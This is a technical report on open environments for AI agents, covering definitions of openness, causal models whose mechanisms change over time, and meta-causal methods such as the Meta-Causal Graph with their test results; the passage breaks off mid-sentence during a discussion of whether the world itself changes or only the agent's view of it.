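# Open environments for agents: causal relations that change over time, and situations never met before

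## What is meant by an open environment

In research on artificial intelligence, an open environment is one whose causal relations change over time and whose problems nobody can list in advance. The idea matters most in work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), where researchers want a machine that can handle problems its makers did not prepare it for. *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (Xu and Ren, 2022) gives the shortest form of the definition, calling an environment open if its causal relations vary over time "to some extent".

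In this report, an agent is any system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue goals. Its environment is everything outside it that produces those observations and responds to those actions. A causal relation holds between two variables when setting one from outside changes the other. For example, opening a tap changes the reading on the water meter, but moving the meter's needle by hand does not affect the tap. Xu and Ren call this "causation" and admit that the term needs further clarification.

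"To some extent" here means that only some things change. In the artificial world they sketch, the relations among the smallest parts stay fixed while those among larger wholes keep changing. They compare this with the actual world, where the dynamics of particles are stable but the weather over a region is not.

They classify the environment of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as artificial, simple and closed. The rules never change, and every problem is a position on the same board. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image classifiers, is actual, complex and closed. The photographs come from the real world and vary widely, but the collection and its categories do not change. The world that humans face is actual, complex and open.

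ImageNet and the human world differ only in the last respect, so complexity cannot be what separates them. *Causality in the human niche* (2025), an article on what machine learning might learn from human causal reasoning, makes the same distinction. It says that closed systems can be complex too, but that open-ended ones also allow something truly new to appear. A simple environment can also have changing causal relations. For example, if an electrician comes at unpredictable times to swap the wires in a room with two switches and one lamp, the switch that lights the lamp differs from week to week.

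The lamp room also shows that the short definition is incomplete. Xu and Ren explain a closed environment as one whose problems human developers can solve one by one, and a developer can solve the lamp room completely by having the agent try one switch and, if the lamp stays dark, the other. The wiring varies, but only within a range that the developer can write down beforehand. Changing causal relations alone therefore do not guarantee that the agent, rather than the developer, solves the problems. Xu and Ren require an open test environment to have both varying causal relations and a continuing supply of new problems, and the lamp room lacks the second.

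### Generalisation and adaptation

Xu and Ren require two things of an agent in an open environment. First, it should generalise, which means using past experience to act reasonably in an unknown scene (a situation or problem it has not met before) without practising first. Second, it should adapt, which means that after meeting a series of similar problems, it should get better at them as quickly and as far as it can.

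When a driver who learned on right-hand roads arrives in a country that drives on the left, getting out of the airport car park without an accident is generalisation, while driving home a month later without having to think about it is adaptation. *Causality in the human niche* gives a purer example of generalisation, in which people readily predict that a balloon falling onto a porcupine's back will pop and startle the porcupine, even though they have no experience of such an event.

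An agent can have one of these abilities without the other. A program may reach expert play after millions of games and still have no sensible first move in an unfamiliar game. An assistant that reasons well by analogy but keeps no memory from day to day will handle its hundredth encounter with a problem no better than its first. In the test that Xu and Ren propose, the drop in an agent's performance just after the causal relations change reflects how well it generalises, and how quickly and how far its performance then improves reflects how well it adapts.

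They make adaptation more demanding by also requiring the agent to match, on a specific task, a system built for that task alone, without losing the ability to adapt to new ones. They largely follow François Chollet on generalisation; his scale ends with unknown tasks in unknown domains. They side with Pei Wang on what it means to adapt.

### Wang's account and Xu's revision

*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources." In Xu and Ren's summary, an intelligent system is finite, so it has too little memory and time. It works in real time, so several tasks may arrive together and one may interrupt another. It is also open, meaning that nobody specified the content of its tasks before building it.

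This kind of openness concerns the content of the input, not its form. In the online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang concedes that no system can take in every form of information, because its input devices limit it. But the AI systems Wang had in mind also could not accept some inputs that they could recognise, such as a report that conflicted with earlier information or a task beyond their current abilities.

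"Insufficient" is also a stronger word than "limited". Every computer has limits, but Wang points out that an ordinary program's knowledge and resources are sufficient for its goals, because the program does not try anything beyond them. For example, if the disk is too full to save a file, the user, not the computer, decides how to make space.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter have objected that a definition of intelligence should not include resource limits. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computation, they argue, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Wang answers that limited and unlimited systems have fundamentally different properties, and that a limited system does not necessarily become more like an unlimited one as its resources grow. Whichever side is right about the definition, resource limits can still matter for openness. Deciding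 what to forget is a large part of what makes a changing environment hard, and an agent that could keep its whole past and check every hypothesis against it would never have to do so.

Open tasks, in Wang's sense, and changing causal relations can each occur without the other. A repair shop may receive kinds of devices that nobody foresaw, even though the physics inside them has not changed. A heating controller's task stays the same, but if the house loses insulation, the same amount of heating will warm it less.

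*What is Meant by AGI?* (Xu, 2024) brings the two conditions together. It defines general intelligence as the capability to adapt to an open environment with limited computational resources, and explains "open" at more length than the 2022 paper, of which Xu was the first author. An agent spends its life in a relatively limited area and does not know the circumstances beyond it. Its environment may therefore change, even fundamentally, and new experience may overturn regularities it had recognised. No one has drawn a clear boundary around the problems it will have to solve, either.

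An agent with limited resources in such an environment will lack the knowledge and resources for some of what it meets, so insufficiency follows from the definition and no longer has to be assumed. Xu therefore regards Wang's definition of intelligence as almost equivalent to the new definition of general intelligence. In *Pathways to AGI*, a critical survey of where AGI research is heading, Fletcher and Khan (2026) also treat the two as one tradition centred on adaptation.

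In the 2022 definition, the environment's causal relations change. In the 2024 revision, the change can also come from the agent leaving its small area. For example, a cook from the coast knows that water boils at 100 °C, then moves to a mountain village and finds that it boils at 90 °C. The old regularity no longer holds, even though no law of nature has changed.

Xu also defines adaptation, which from outside appears as a tendency for a system's performance, by some measure, to improve while the environment is relatively stable, and from inside as a change in the system's state in certain directions. Stability matters because no system could perform well if the future were not at all consistent with past experience. An agent can therefore adapt only where conditions stay the same long enough to learn from. A regime is a period or condition in which one causal structure holds.

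### Other uses of the word "open"

AI researchers use "open" in several further senses. Xu (2024), in *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, sorts them into partially and fully open worlds, and argues that only fully open worlds are suitable for evaluating intelligence, since partially open ones tend to shift attention to skills for particular problems. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), on training general agents, draws a more concrete distinction between adding tasks under fixed rules and constructing new worlds with different rules. Most of the other senses of "open" allow both, unlike Xu and Ren's.

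*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) defines the field by sudden, unannounced changes that degrade an agent's performance because its designers did not anticipate them or its training data did not cover them. The agent must recover by itself, with little time and little experience. Such a change, which breaks an assumption the agent's model or strategy relied on, is called a novelty. A US defence research programme on novelties sorted them into eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess. In some examples the rules change, so that every piece moves forward one square every three turns, or a player who captures a piece also loses one. In others the rules stay the same, but the opponent tries a new opening or takes longer over each move.

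Holder and colleagues also count as novel the "cyclic attacks" that opponents have used against deep-learning Go programs. So even in Go, the standard example of a closed environment, an agent can meet situations that its training did not cover. Whether that makes Go open depends on whether one counts the opponent as part of the environment. The rules of the game stay the same, but the opponent is part of everything outside the agent, so if its replies now depend on the position in a new way, a causal relation in the environment has changed.

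In work on several agents acting together, openness usually concerns who and what is present. Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, describe three forms. Agents may leave or join, as when a firefighting robot goes off to recharge. Tasks may appear or vanish, as when new passengers request rides. An agent's capabilities, preferences or goals may also change, as when an employee moves into a new role. *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* (2026) studies such groups in bandit problems, which are repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. According to that paper, recent work has assumed that the active agents come from a fixed pool of bounded size. A developer could in principle list every possible team from such a pool beforehand, just as one could list the possible wirings of the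 lamp room.

Another sense of "open environment" has come with software agents that run on large pretrained models. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) argues that an environment is open when no complete task-specific model captures the relevance and effects of the things the agent has to deal with. Unpredictability does not make it open, in Foster's view, since any distributed system faces that. *Work Agents*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), similarly grades digital work by how much the agent must find out while acting. In one benchmark task, a customer wants a bank card unlocked, and the agent has to look up the existing policy and the card's status to learn that a security hold already in place forbids this.

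*Open-environment Machine Learning* (Zhou, 2022) uses "open" to describe learning tasks whose important factors change: new classes emerge, input features appear and disappear, the data distribution shifts, or the objective varies.

| Sense of "open" | What makes the environment open | Does it imply changing causal relations? |
|---|---|---|
| Open-world AI (Holder and colleagues) | A sudden, unannounced change that degrades performance | Only for some novelties, such as a new rule of capture in chess |
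| Open multi-agent systems (Saleh Abadi and Soh) | Agents or tasks come and go; agents' abilities or goals change | No for comings and goings, which can follow one constant rule; a changed ability does alter what an action brings about |
| Agentic software (Foster) | No complete task-specific model | No; the agent may simply not know relations that are constant |
| Open-environment machine learning (Zhou) | Classes, features, data or objectives change | No, though a shift in the data may come from such a change |

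### Causal models and decision processes

A heated house can illustrate most of the terms researchers use for open environments. Let $O$ be the outdoor temperature, $H$ the number of degrees the heater adds, and $T$ the indoor temperature. A thermostat measures $O$ and is set to keep $T$ at 20 °C.

A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The house has three: $O \to H$, because the thermostat turns up the heater in cold weather; $O \to T$, because cold gets in; and $H \to T$. All the causal relations together are the causal structure. A *mechanism* is the rule by which one variable takes its value from its direct causes. In an idealised house, on days no warmer than 20 °C, the mechanisms are

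$$H = 20 - O, \qquad T = O + H.$$

At 5 °C outside the heater adds 15 degrees, and at 12 °C it adds 8. The room is at 20 °C both times.

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. If someone switches off the heater on the 5-degree day, the arrow $O \to H$ no longer operates and the room falls to 5 °C. Observing that the heater is at zero is different, because with a working thermostat this happens only when it is 20 °C outside, and then the room is at 20 °C too. The usual notation is $P(T \mid do(H=0))$ for the intervention and $P(T \mid H=0)$ for the observation. An agent that learned only from the house's records would see a constant indoor temperature whatever the heater did, and might well conclude that the heater has no effect on it.

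If a window jams half open, the heater warms the room only half as much, so $T = O + H/2$. When it is 5 °C outside, the room reaches 12.5 °C. The mechanism that determines $T$ has changed, but the causal graph still has all its arrows. If instead the thermostat's sensor fails and the heater sticks at one setting, $H$ no longer depends on $O$, and the arrow $O \to H$ disappears. Either event changes a causal relation and begins a new regime.

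A causal graph does not represent goals. For an agent that acts repeatedly to earn reward, researchers usually model the environment as a *Markov decision process*, which Saleh Abadi and Soh write as a tuple $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$. At each step the agent observes a state $s_t$ from $S$, takes an action $a_t$ from $A$, and receives the reward $R(s_t, a_t)$. $P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$ gives the probabilities of the next state. For a program that controls the heater directly, the state might be the two temperatures, the actions the heater settings, and the reward comfort minus fuel cost.

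The agent looks for a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, that maximizes the expected value of $\sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k}$. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward two steps away is multiplied by 0.81. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

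The process is *stationary* if $P$ and $R$ are the same at every step. For the heater program, the jammed window makes the process non-stationary, because the same temperatures and the same setting now lead to a colder room than last week. The process becomes stationary again if the state includes the window's position and windows jam according to a constant rule. Whether an environment is stationary therefore depends on the variables used to describe it.

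Two recent models of wildfire fighting, from overlapping teams, show how much can hang on the description. In both, fires ignite and burn out, and firefighters drop out when they run short of suppressant. Saleh Abadi, Eck and colleagues (2026), in *TANDEM*, count the current fires as part of the state and use one function,

$$\phi(s', \mathbf{o}', I' \mid \mathbf{a}, s, I),$$

for the probability of the next state $s'$, the next observations $\mathbf{o}'$ and the next team $I'$, given the present actions, state and team. Fires and firefighters come and go, and $\phi$ stays the same throughout. Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *PLATO*, work with a game that carries a time index, $M^t = \Psi(M, X^t, N^t)$. Whenever the set of tasks $X^t$ or the set of agents $N^t$ changes, the generator $\Psi$ produces the states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards afresh from a base game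 $M$. A new fire changes the rules of the game in PLATO and only its state in TANDEM.

Saleh Abadi and Soh judged, on conceptual grounds, which assumptions each form of openness breaks. When agents join or leave permanently, it is no longer safe to assume that the set of agents is fixed, that the reward function is stationary, or that the same action in the same state has similar outcomes. When tasks arrive or disappear permanently, the assumptions of a fixed task set and a stationary reward function fail, while the link between action and outcome only becomes more complicated. In their judgement, no form of openness breaks the Markov property outright, though agents that leave temporarily or whose preferences change make it harder to satisfy.

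A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which an agent learned and those in which it acts. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), which studies a model that makes predictions from tables of data, separates two kinds. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, $p(x)$, changes while the conditional probability of the output, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. In concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes while $p(x)$ stays the same. For example, a program might predict the indoor temperature from the outdoor temperature and the heater setting. In spring it faces covariate shift, because mild days become common but the house responds to them as before. If a window jams open, the program faces concept shift, because the mechanism in the house has changed and the same inputs now go with a colder room.

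*Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with the best available policy. Over $n$ steps it is

$$\mathrm{Regret}_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \left( r_t^{*} - r_t \right),$$

where $r_t^{*}$ is the expected reward of the best available policy at step $t$ and $r_t$ that of the agent. Suppose slot machine A pays 0.6 per play on average and machine B pays 0.5. An agent that plays B in 100 of 1,000 rounds has an expected regret of 10.

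If the two machines swap payoffs after round 500, an agent that stays with A throughout collects 550 on average. It would have collected the same by staying with B, so its regret against the best single machine is zero. But an agent that switched from A to B after round 500 would have collected 600 on average, and measured against that policy, the first agent's regret is 50. In a changing environment, a regret figure therefore means little without knowing which policies are allowed in the comparison.

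## How causal relations change over time, and how the change is modelled

The jammed window in the heated house changed only one number in one mechanism. Other changes are more fundamental, and an agent has to revise a different part of its model for each.

The strength of a causal relation can change. As brake pads wear down, the same squeeze of the lever slows a bicycle less. An arrow can also appear or disappear. Pairing a phone with a loudspeaker adds an arrow from the phone's volume slider to how loud the room is, and unpairing them removes it.

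An arrow in a causal graph can change its type or its direction. Water helps a potted plant until the soil is soaked, and after that more water harms it. The arrow from water to health remains, but its type changes from help to harm. The direction changes in an electric car, where the motor turns the wheels on the flat but the wheels turn the motor on a long descent.

Finally, a new variable can begin to affect an outcome. A commuter's journey time depends on the weather and the traffic until a railway company builds a level crossing on the route. After that, it also depends on the train timetable, which the commuter had no reason to consider before.

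Several of these changes can happen together. Neuroscience News' *AI Model Reveals Shifting Cause-and-Effect in Complex Systems* describes TACI, a method that tracks changes in both the strength and the direction of causal interactions. In brain recordings, TACI detected differences in connectivity before, during and after anaesthesia.

### Mechanisms with a time index

A structural causal model writes each mechanism as an equation. For an agent that acts repeatedly, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use three:

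$$A_t = f_A(S_t, U_t), \qquad R_t = f_R(S_t, A_t, U_t), \qquad S_{t+1} = f_S(S_t, A_t, U_t).$$

The action $A_t$, the reward $R_t$ and the next state $S_{t+1}$ each depend on the present state and on hidden influences $U_t$. The states and actions have a time index, but the functions $f$ do not, so the mechanisms stay the same however much the values vary. To describe an open environment, the functions need a time index as well:

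$$X_i^t = f_i^t\left(\mathrm{Pa}_i^t,\, U_i^t\right), \qquad i \in V^t.$$

Here $V^t$ is the list of variables at time $t$, $\mathrm{Pa}_i^t$ contains the direct causes ("parents") of variable $i$, and $U_i^t$ stands for everything else that affects it. Each kind of change alters a particular part of this equation.

| Kind of change | Example | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Worn brake pads | The function $f_i^t$, while the parents stay the same |
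| Arrow appears or disappears | Pairing a phone with a loudspeaker | The parent set $\mathrm{Pa}_i^t$, and the function with it |
| Type | Water on soaked soil | The function $f_i^t$, so far that the effect reverses |
| Direction | Motor and wheels on a descent | The parent sets of both variables |
| New variable | Level crossing | The list $V^t$, and the parent sets of whatever the new variable affects |

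A change in the spread of $U_i^t$ alone, such as a month of wilder weather, leaves all the causal relations as they were.

The boundaries between these kinds of change are not sharp. In the linear mechanism $Y = b_t X + U$, a fall in $b_t$ from 2 to 1 is a change of strength. If $b_t$ reaches zero, the arrow from $X$ to $Y$ disappears, and if $b_t$ becomes negative, the arrow changes type. Whether a very weak arrow counts as present depends on how large an effect one ignores.

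The time index also allows too much. If every function could be different at every step, the agent would see each one in operation only once and could learn nothing from it. Researchers therefore usually assume a limited number of regimes that come back:

$$X_i^t = f_i^{(u_t)}\left(\mathrm{Pa}_i^{(u_t)},\, U_i^t\right), \qquad u_t \in \{1, \dots, K\}.$$

The label $u_t$ identifies the regime at time $t$, so the agent can use all the observations from one regime to learn that regime's mechanisms. But this version has a single list of variables, without a time index.

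### The locked door

*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a door that opens when pushed unless someone has locked it. Suppose a push opens the door 90% of the time when it is unlocked and never when it is locked. A robot pushes 100 times, and the door is unlocked for 80 of those pushes, so the door opens 72 times. If the robot pools all 100 results, it will conclude that a push works 72% of the time.

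That figure is accurate as an average over the doors the robot met, but it doesn't match any individual door. If half the doors are locked tomorrow, the figure will drop to 45%, although neither kind of door has changed.

The pooled figure is also a poor guide to what to do next. Suppose a second robot knows about the two regimes, and the lock stays as it is between pushes. Before the first push, this robot gives a 20% chance that the door is locked. After one failed push the chance is

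$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 71\%,$$

and after two failures it is 96%. The chance that a third push will work is then about 3%, so the robot should look for a key. The robot with the pooled estimate still expects a third push to work 72% of the time.

One remedy is to treat the lock as a variable. Let $P$ be 1 if the robot pushes, $L$ be 1 if the door is locked, and $W$ be a chance factor that is 1 in 90% of cases. Then the door opens when

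$$O = P\,(1 - L)\,W$$

equals 1. This equation never changes, which is why Zhao and colleagues regard apparent drift as a fixed law seen through a narrow window. But the ordinary causal graph of this equation has an arrow from $P$ to $O$ at all times, because pushing makes a difference in at least some circumstances. The graph does not show whether the arrow operates now, and that is what a robot in front of a door needs to know.

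### Meta-causal models

Willig, Tobiasch and colleagues (2024), in *Systems with Switching Causal Relations*, treat the current pattern of causal arrows as a state that can change. They start from an underlying process, made up of the complete states of a system and a rule that takes each state to the next. One of their examples is a game of tag. If Ann and Ben are playing, the complete state includes where they are, how fast they are running and who is "it".

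The modeller then chooses the variables to describe, such as the two positions, and gives each ordered pair of variables a type. A type is a label for how one variable currently affects the other, such as "reinforcing", "suppressing" or "no influence". In tag, the player who is "it" moves towards the other, who moves away. If Ann is "it", the types form the matrix

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} \cdot & \text{flees} \\ \text{chases} & \cdot \end{pmatrix}.$$

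Rows stand for causes and columns for effects, with Ann first in both. The dots mark each player's influence on their own later position, which is left out here. The top right entry means that Ben flees from Ann, and the bottom left entry means that Ann chases Ben. When Ann tags Ben, the two labels swap places. A causal graph without types would have arrows in both directions before and after the tag, so it would not show the change.

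Willig and colleagues call such a matrix a meta-causal state. Their meta-causal model is a finite-state machine, meaning a finite list of states with a rule for moving between them. Here the rule determines the next matrix from the present matrix and the state of the underlying process. Each of the two pairs can have one of three labels ("chases", "flees" or "no influence"), so there are nine possible matrices, and the game of tag uses two of them.

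A door with two locks shows why the rule needs the underlying state as well as the matrix. Pushing the door has no effect if either lock is shut, so the matrix is the same whether one lock is shut or both are. Opening a shut lock creates the arrow from pushing the door to the door opening only if the other lock is already open, so someone who knew only the matrix could not predict whether the arrow would appear.

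Meta-causal states, by design, do not include the strength of causal relations. A bicycle with worn brakes is in the same state as one with new brakes, as long as squeezing the lever slows it. This keeps the model compact, but an agent that must judge its stopping distance also needs to know how strongly the brakes slow the bicycle.

#### Arrows that depend on a policy or on the system itself

Willig and colleagues also describe an agent whose policy creates a causal arrow. Suppose a delivery robot always moves to where a courier has just been. If someone moves the courier, the robot's position changes too, so an ordinary causal analysis traces the robot's position back to the courier. But the arrow exists only because the robot's policy is to follow the courier. If someone changes the policy to "stay put", the courier's movements no longer affect the robot's position. In the lecture slides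 *Beyond Causal Parrots* (2025), Willig describes the aim as explaining why causal links exist, in addition to tracing effects back to causes.

An agent changes its policy as it learns, so it may add and remove arrows in the causal graph of the system it is trying to model. Data it collected under an earlier policy can then come from a different causal structure, even if no one else has changed the environment.

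Nor does a switch need to come from a policy or any other outside setting. In another example from Willig and colleagues, a person's stress level affects the same person's stress on the following day. Low stress tends to die down, while high stress feeds on itself. A made-up formula shows how one unchanging equation can do both:

$$S_{t+1} = \frac{S_t^2}{50}.$$

A stress level of 40 falls to 32 the next day, but a level of 60 rises to 72. The arrow from stress to later stress switches from suppressing to reinforcing at 50. An outside event, such as an argument at work that raises the level from 40 to 60, can push the person past this tipping point, and stress then keeps rising even if nothing else goes wrong.

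#### Recovering the number of mechanisms from data

An agent usually has no labels showing which regime produced each observation. Willig and colleagues tested whether a method could infer the number of mechanisms from unlabelled data. They used the simplest case, two variables with linear relations, in which each mechanism corresponds to a straight line through part of the data. They generated 100 data sets for each true number of mechanisms. The results in one of the settings they tried were as follows.

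| True number of mechanisms | Right answer | Wrong answer | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 17 | 2 |
| 2 | 54 | 5 | 41 |
| 3 | 22 | 10 | 68 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 92 |

The number of right answers falls from 81 to 7, mainly because the method increasingly often reaches no decision. When it did decide, it was right in 54 of 59 cases with two mechanisms, 22 of 32 with three, and 7 of 8 with four, though eight cases are too few to conclude much from. For an agent, an undecided result is less harmful than a wrong model, but it still leaves the agent without a model to act on.

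The 17 errors in cases with a single mechanism are a different problem, because the method detected switching where none had occurred. Willig and colleagues leave whole causal graphs to future work. A graph of ten variables has 90 ordered pairs, and other variables would also affect the relation in many of them.

#### Interventions that change the structure

Researchers often summarise an intervention by its average treatment effect, the average difference it makes to an outcome. Willig, Woydt and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Causal Dynamics Matter* that this summary assumes repeated interventions will keep having the same effect. If a treatment alters the causal structure, its average effect so far can mislead us about its later effects.

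Willig's slides compare two fever drugs. Drug A has a stronger direct effect than drug B but suppresses the development of immunity more. In an invented example, a healthy patient on drug A has a 20% chance of falling ill in any week, and an ill patient has an 80% chance of recovering. On drug B the chances are 10% and 60%. Drug A ends a fever faster, but in the long run its patients spend $0.2/(0.2+0.8) = 20\%$ of their weeks ill, compared with $0.1/(0.1+0.6) \approx 14\%$ for drug B.

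The follow-up work estimates the probabilities of transitions between meta-causal states. The method identifies the current state from data, runs the system forward and identifies the state again. From many such pairs of states, it calculates how likely each transition is. A planner can use these probabilities to assess how stable a desirable state is and what route the system might take to reach it.

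The slides also describe a judge who notices that tiredness leads to biased decisions when cases are complex. Since tiredness causes bias only under certain conditions, the judge could avoid the bias by hearing complex cases while still fresh.

### The Meta-Causal Graph

Zhao and colleagues ask how an agent could learn the different regimes by acting. Their Meta-Causal Graph combines a collection of causal graphs over the same variables, called subgraphs, with a map $C$ that assigns each observed state $x$ to a "meta state" $u = C(x)$. The meta state determines which subgraph holds. In the door example, only one of the two subgraphs has an arrow from pushing to opening, and the map selects a subgraph for each door according to its lock.

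Any two subgraphs must differ in at least one arrow. A stiff door that opens on 60% of pushes therefore belongs to the same meta state as a smooth one that opens on 90%. The observed state must also contain enough information to tell the regimes apart. If a locked door looks exactly like an unlocked one, the map assigns both to the same meta state.

#### What an agent can identify, and the pooling assumption

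Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent can recover the true division into meta states, apart from the names it gives them. They also prove that allowing for more meta states than exist does no harm, because the surplus ones merely duplicate true ones. Both results rest on an assumption about what happens when an agent pools data from several regimes and learns one graph $\hat{G}$ from them. In that graph, the parents of each variable should be all the parents it has in any of the regimes:

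$$\mathrm{Pa}_{\hat{G}}(X_j) = \bigcup_{i \in S_D} \mathrm{Pa}_{G_i}(X_j).$$

Here $S_D$ is the set of regimes that contributed data.

The proof compares the average number of arrows. Suppose again that the door is unlocked for 80% of pushes. A model with two separate meta states uses one arrow for 80% of the data and none for the rest, so the average is 0.8. If the model merges the two states, the pooled graph has the arrow for all the data, and the average is 1. An agent that looks for the fewest arrows consistent with its data will therefore keep the two meta states separate.

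One step in the published proof is that the merged graph always has more arrows than either of the originals. This is overstated, since in the door example the merged graph has exactly as many arrows as the graph for the unlocked door. The argument works without this step because the average still rises.

A more serious problem is that the pooling assumption can fail when opposite effects cancel out. Zhao and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that standard methods tend to include every arrow the data support, since otherwise they would miss real causal relations. But if water helps the plant in half of the data and harms it equally in the other half, a method that looks for a linear trend in the pooled data will find none and leave out the arrow. Merging the regimes then makes the graph simpler, so the argument from the number of arrows no longer works.

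Pooling can also add a false arrow. Ice cream sales and sunburn both rise in summer, so they are correlated in data from the whole year even if neither affects the other in any season. This also breaks the assumption, but it doesn't weaken the proof in the same way, because the extra arrow makes merging even less attractive.

Once the agent has separated the regimes, it must find the direction of each causal arrow. Zhao and colleagues show that interventions determine every direction if, for each connected pair of variables, at least one intervention sets exactly one of the two. If the agent sets one variable at a time and already knows which pairs are connected, the number of variables it must set depends on how they are connected. For ten variables, one is enough if all the arrows run from a single cause to the other nine, five are needed if the variables form a chain, and nine are needed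 if every pair is connected.

#### Curiosity and intervention

The agent learns in a loop. A neural network turns the observed state into a list of numbers, and the agent assigns the state to the nearest of several stored prototypes, one for each meta state. A second network uses that prototype to estimate the probability of every possible arrow in the causal graph. The agent then chooses an intervention, observes what follows, and updates both the arrows and its predictions of the next state. A penalty on the number of arrows keeps the graphs simple.

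A curiosity reward guides the choice of interventions. It adds up the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, of all the arrows in the present meta state:

$$R = \sum_{i,j} H\!\left(\hat{M}_{C(x)}[i,j]\right),$$

where $\hat{M}_{C(x)}[i,j]$ is the estimated probability of an arrow from variable $i$ to variable $j$. An arrow with a probability of 50% contributes one bit, the maximum, and an arrow with a probability of 99% contributes only 0.08 bits. A robot that already understands unlocked doors will therefore gain more from trying locked ones.

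This works only if the robot is uncertain about what it doesn't know. The first time it meets a locked door, the nearest prototype may well be the one for unlocked doors. If so, the robot will be confident but wrong about the arrow, and the reward will give it no reason to investigate. It will have to use failed predictions to correct the mistake.

The agent tests an arrow by comparing how likely the outcome was with and without the intervention:

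$$\Delta_{ij} = \log P(X_j^{t+1} \mid X^t, do(X_i = x_i')) - \log P(X_j^{t+1} \mid X^t).$$

If an unlocked door swings open by itself 1% of the time but opens on 90% of pushes, an opening after a push gives $\Delta = \ln 90 \approx 4.5$. A positive $\Delta$ raises the estimated probability that the arrow exists, and a negative $\Delta$ lowers it.

### How well the Meta-Causal Graph works in tests

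The main test environment, called Chemical, has ten objects, each in one of five colours. Changing one object's colour sets off changes in the objects that depend on it, and the goal is to reach a given pattern of colours. In the Fork task, the objects follow a fork-shaped graph while the root object is red. Otherwise they follow a full graph, in which an arrow joins every pair of objects. The Chain task replaces the fork with a chain. During testing, Zhao and colleagues corrupted the values of two, four or six objects with noise, so the agents faced unfamiliar states.

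In the Fork task with two noisy objects, the new method predicted the next state correctly 63.2% of the time, averaged over eight runs (standard deviation 13.9 points). The next-best method, FCDL, reached 57.8% (9.9 points), and a plain neural network reached 31.1% (1.7 points). The lead over the plain network is far too large to be chance. The lead over FCDL is 5.4 points with a standard error of about 6, so it is weak evidence on its own. The new method also beat FCDL in the other five conditions, which had more noise or used the Chain task, but only by 1.0 to 2.3 points.

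FCDL also learns a different graph for different states, using the same kind of prototypes, but it does not seek out informative interventions. CDL and GRADER, which learn a single causal graph for all states, reached only 35.6% and 37.9% in the Fork task with two noisy objects. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from letting the graph depend on the state, and the contribution of curiosity and intervention is less certain.

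Zhao and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. According to the slides for the conference version, *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents in Open-ended Worlds* (2025), accuracy in the same condition fell to 48.3% without curiosity and to 58.2% without the interventional check. But with four noisy objects, removing the check raised accuracy in the Fork task from 50.5% to 51.7%, and removing curiosity raised it in the Chain task from 49.8% to 50.6%.

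The learned graphs give better evidence for intervention. In one example of the full graph in the slides, the true structure has 45 arrows between different objects. The new method gave 43 of them a probability above one half, and FCDL gave 27. This is a single example, but it suggests that two models with similar predictive accuracy can differ considerably in how much of the causal structure they find.

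In a separate task, Magnetic, a robot arm moves a ball near a fixed box, and the two attract each other only if both are red. The new method's average reward was 3.19 (standard deviation 0.14), compared with 2.85 (0.47) for the next-best method, NCD.

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of prototypes. With two, the number the environment requires, the method learned two distinct graphs. With four, some graphs were nearly identical and one was rarely used, which is consistent with the theorem that surplus meta states do no harm. The researchers also report that having too few prototypes hurts performance, but the numbers they list are 2, 4, 8 and 16, none of which is below the required two.

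### Unreachable states and new variables

An agent can learn about a regime only if it can reach it. Zhao and colleagues give an example with two variables that each take the value 0 or 1, where the agent can set only the first. After each intervention, the environment swaps the two values. Starting from (0, 0), the agent sets the first variable to 1, and the swap produces (0, 1). The agent then sets the first variable to 1 again and reaches (1, 1), so it can visit all four combinations. Without the swap, the second variable would stay at 0, and the agent would never discover a causal relation that holds only when that variable is 1. Interventions may also take a lot of resources, which the method does not yet take into account.

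Even an agent that could reach every state and run unlimited experiments would have a fixed list of variables. Willig and colleagues' matrix has a row and a column for each variable, and Zhao and colleagues' subgraphs all join the same set of points. When the level crossing opens on the commuter's route, neither model has a place for the train timetable. Each can only represent the new delays as chance, or as a new relation among the variables it already has. A designer could reserve an empty row for a future variable, but would still have to decide in advance how the agent should measure it.

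Zhao and colleagues also assume that the Meta-Causal Graph as a whole never changes, so the root object's colour always determines which arrows operate by the same rule. A developer who knew this rule could write out both graphs beforehand. The Chemical environment, like the lamp room, therefore does not meet Xu and Ren's requirements for an open test environment.

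## Whether the world changes or only the agent's view of it

Treating the lock as a variable replaced the door's two regimes with one fixed law. Any changing environment can be redescribed this way, which is the main objection to defining openness by changing causal relations. If a fixed law always lies behind the change, perhaps no environment is really open.

Suppose electricity gets dearer on hot summer days, when people run air conditioners, and on cold winter days, when they heat their homes. With the temperature $T$ in °C and the price $p$ in euros per megawatt-hour, made-up rules for the two regimes might be

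$$p = 10 + 2T \ \text{(summer)}, \qquad p = 80 - 2T \ \text{(winter)}.$$

On a 10-degree day, the price is 30 euros in summer and 60 in winter. Someone who tracks only temperature and price sees the causal relation between them reverse twice a year. Now add a day counter $d$ that runs from 0 to 359 and starts again, and let $z$ be 1 while $d$ is below 180 and 0 otherwise. Then

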